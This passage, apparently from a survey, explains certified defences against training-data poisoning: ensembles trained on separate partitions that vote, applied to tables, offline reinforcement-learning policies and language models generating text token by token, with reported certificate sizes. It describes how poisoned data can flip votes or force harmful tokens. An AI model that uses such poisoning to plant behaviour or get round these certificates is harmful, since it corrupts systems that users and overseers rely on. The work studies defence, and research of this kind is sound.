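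Those figures come from their strongest method, which also lets the training subsets overlap and checks whether some base models can tolerate losing any one example. The defender retrains a model once for each of its training examples, leaving that example out. If the model's prediction stays on the right side of the limit every time, the attacker needs at least two deletions to push it over. If this were true of all five models at or above 190 in the example, the attacker would need four deletions instead of two to overturn the lower limit. But a model with 400 examples would need 400 extra training runs, and the check doesn't cover insertions. The 1% result therefore applies to an attacker who only deletes examples. Hammoudeh and Lowd argue that it also applies when the attacker has only inserted poison, since deleting the poison would restore the clean data.

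Splitting these tables into the largest number of partitions reduced the ensembles' best certified accuracy by up to 28% compared with a model trained on all the data. Image classifiers can recover some of the lost accuracy by using pretrained features or altered copies of the images, but such aids are less readily available for tables.

### Policies learned from recordings

Offline reinforcement learning can train a program to drive or play a game from recordings of earlier attempts, without any practice of its own. The resulting rule for choosing actions is called a policy. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) assigns each whole recording to a partition by hashing it, trains one policy on each partition and has the policies vote on every action. Replacing a recording counts as two changes, as in DPA.

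The vote is often narrow at the moments that matter, such as when a ball is about to reach the paddle. One remedy is to add up the votes from the last few moments. Suppose five driving policies all voted to brake a moment ago, but now only three do. The current 3–2 vote alone has a certificate of 0, but braking leads 8–2 over both moments. A poisoned recording can corrupt one policy and reverse both of its votes, which leaves braking ahead 6–4. A second corrupted policy would reverse the result, so the certificate is 1.

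Adding up votes from successive moments makes sense only if the right action rarely changes between them. Doing so made actions more robust in Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, but the plain vote often did better in Breakout and in a simulated highway.

A stable action at one step doesn't guarantee a good overall result, because one wrong action at another step leads to situations the clean policy would never have met. Wu and colleagues therefore also certify a minimum total reward. Their program computes which actions an attack of a given size could force at each step, follows every resulting sequence, and reports the lowest total reward. This requires an environment where the same action always has the same effect, and the number of branches can grow rapidly with the attack size and the length of the game. With 50 policies, the defence withstood larger attacks in Freeway than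 in the highway task or Breakout. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also certifies both actions and total reward, but its guarantee for an action can fail with a small probability.

### Text written one token at a time

Language models pose a similar problem, since each token they generate affects all the later ones. In Ghitu and Wicker's basic method, the base models vote on the first token, add the winner to the text and then vote on the next. The smallest certificate among the tokens covers the whole passage, because an attack too small to change the outcome of any vote leaves every model with the same text to continue.

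The ensemble has to wait for all its members at every token. Having each model write a whole phrase before the vote reduces this delay. But models that express the same answer in different words then split the vote, so long phrases tend to have small certificates.

For their largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of calls to software tools into 500 partitions of 100. They fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter language model on each partition. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. In the median case, an attacker would need at least 249 changes to force a different valid tool call. The maximum with 500 votes is about 250, so the models must have been almost unanimous. Some of that agreement probably comes from the pretrained model they share, and the certificate does not cover poisoning of that model.

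On a single graphics processor, a response took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made this about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median fell to 163 changes.

A second experiment used conversation, where a good answer can take many forms. Ghitu and Wicker tuned ensembles of 20 models on people's preferences between pairs of answers. They measured how many tokens at the start of an answer an attacker could not change. They also gave the models the first part of known harmful answers and measured how far the text could run before an attacker could force the next harmful token. The table gives average lengths in tokens for one and nine changes to the training data.

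| Base model | Unchanged, plain vote (1 / 9 changes) | Unchanged, with run-off (1 / 9) | Safe from the harmful answer (1 / 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | 6.1 / 0.5 | 8.1 / 0.8 | 20.8 / 9.2 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 5.8 / 0.3 | 8.3 / 0.8 | 20.5 / 8.2 |
| Qwen 1.5, 4 billion | 6.3 / 0.5 | 8.0 / 1.3 | 25.4 / 8.6 |

Guaranteeing the exact wording of an answer beyond the first few words is infeasible, even against a single change. Ruling out one particular harmful answer is more realistic, but an attacker might settle for a paraphrase that the certificate doesn't cover.

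These guarantees apply to fine-tuning data. No published certificate appears to cover a large language model's pretraining data. Withstanding 250 planted documents there would require at least 500 partitions. A separate model would have to be pretrained from scratch on each partition, with at most 0.2% of the corpus, and all of the models would have to run for every token.
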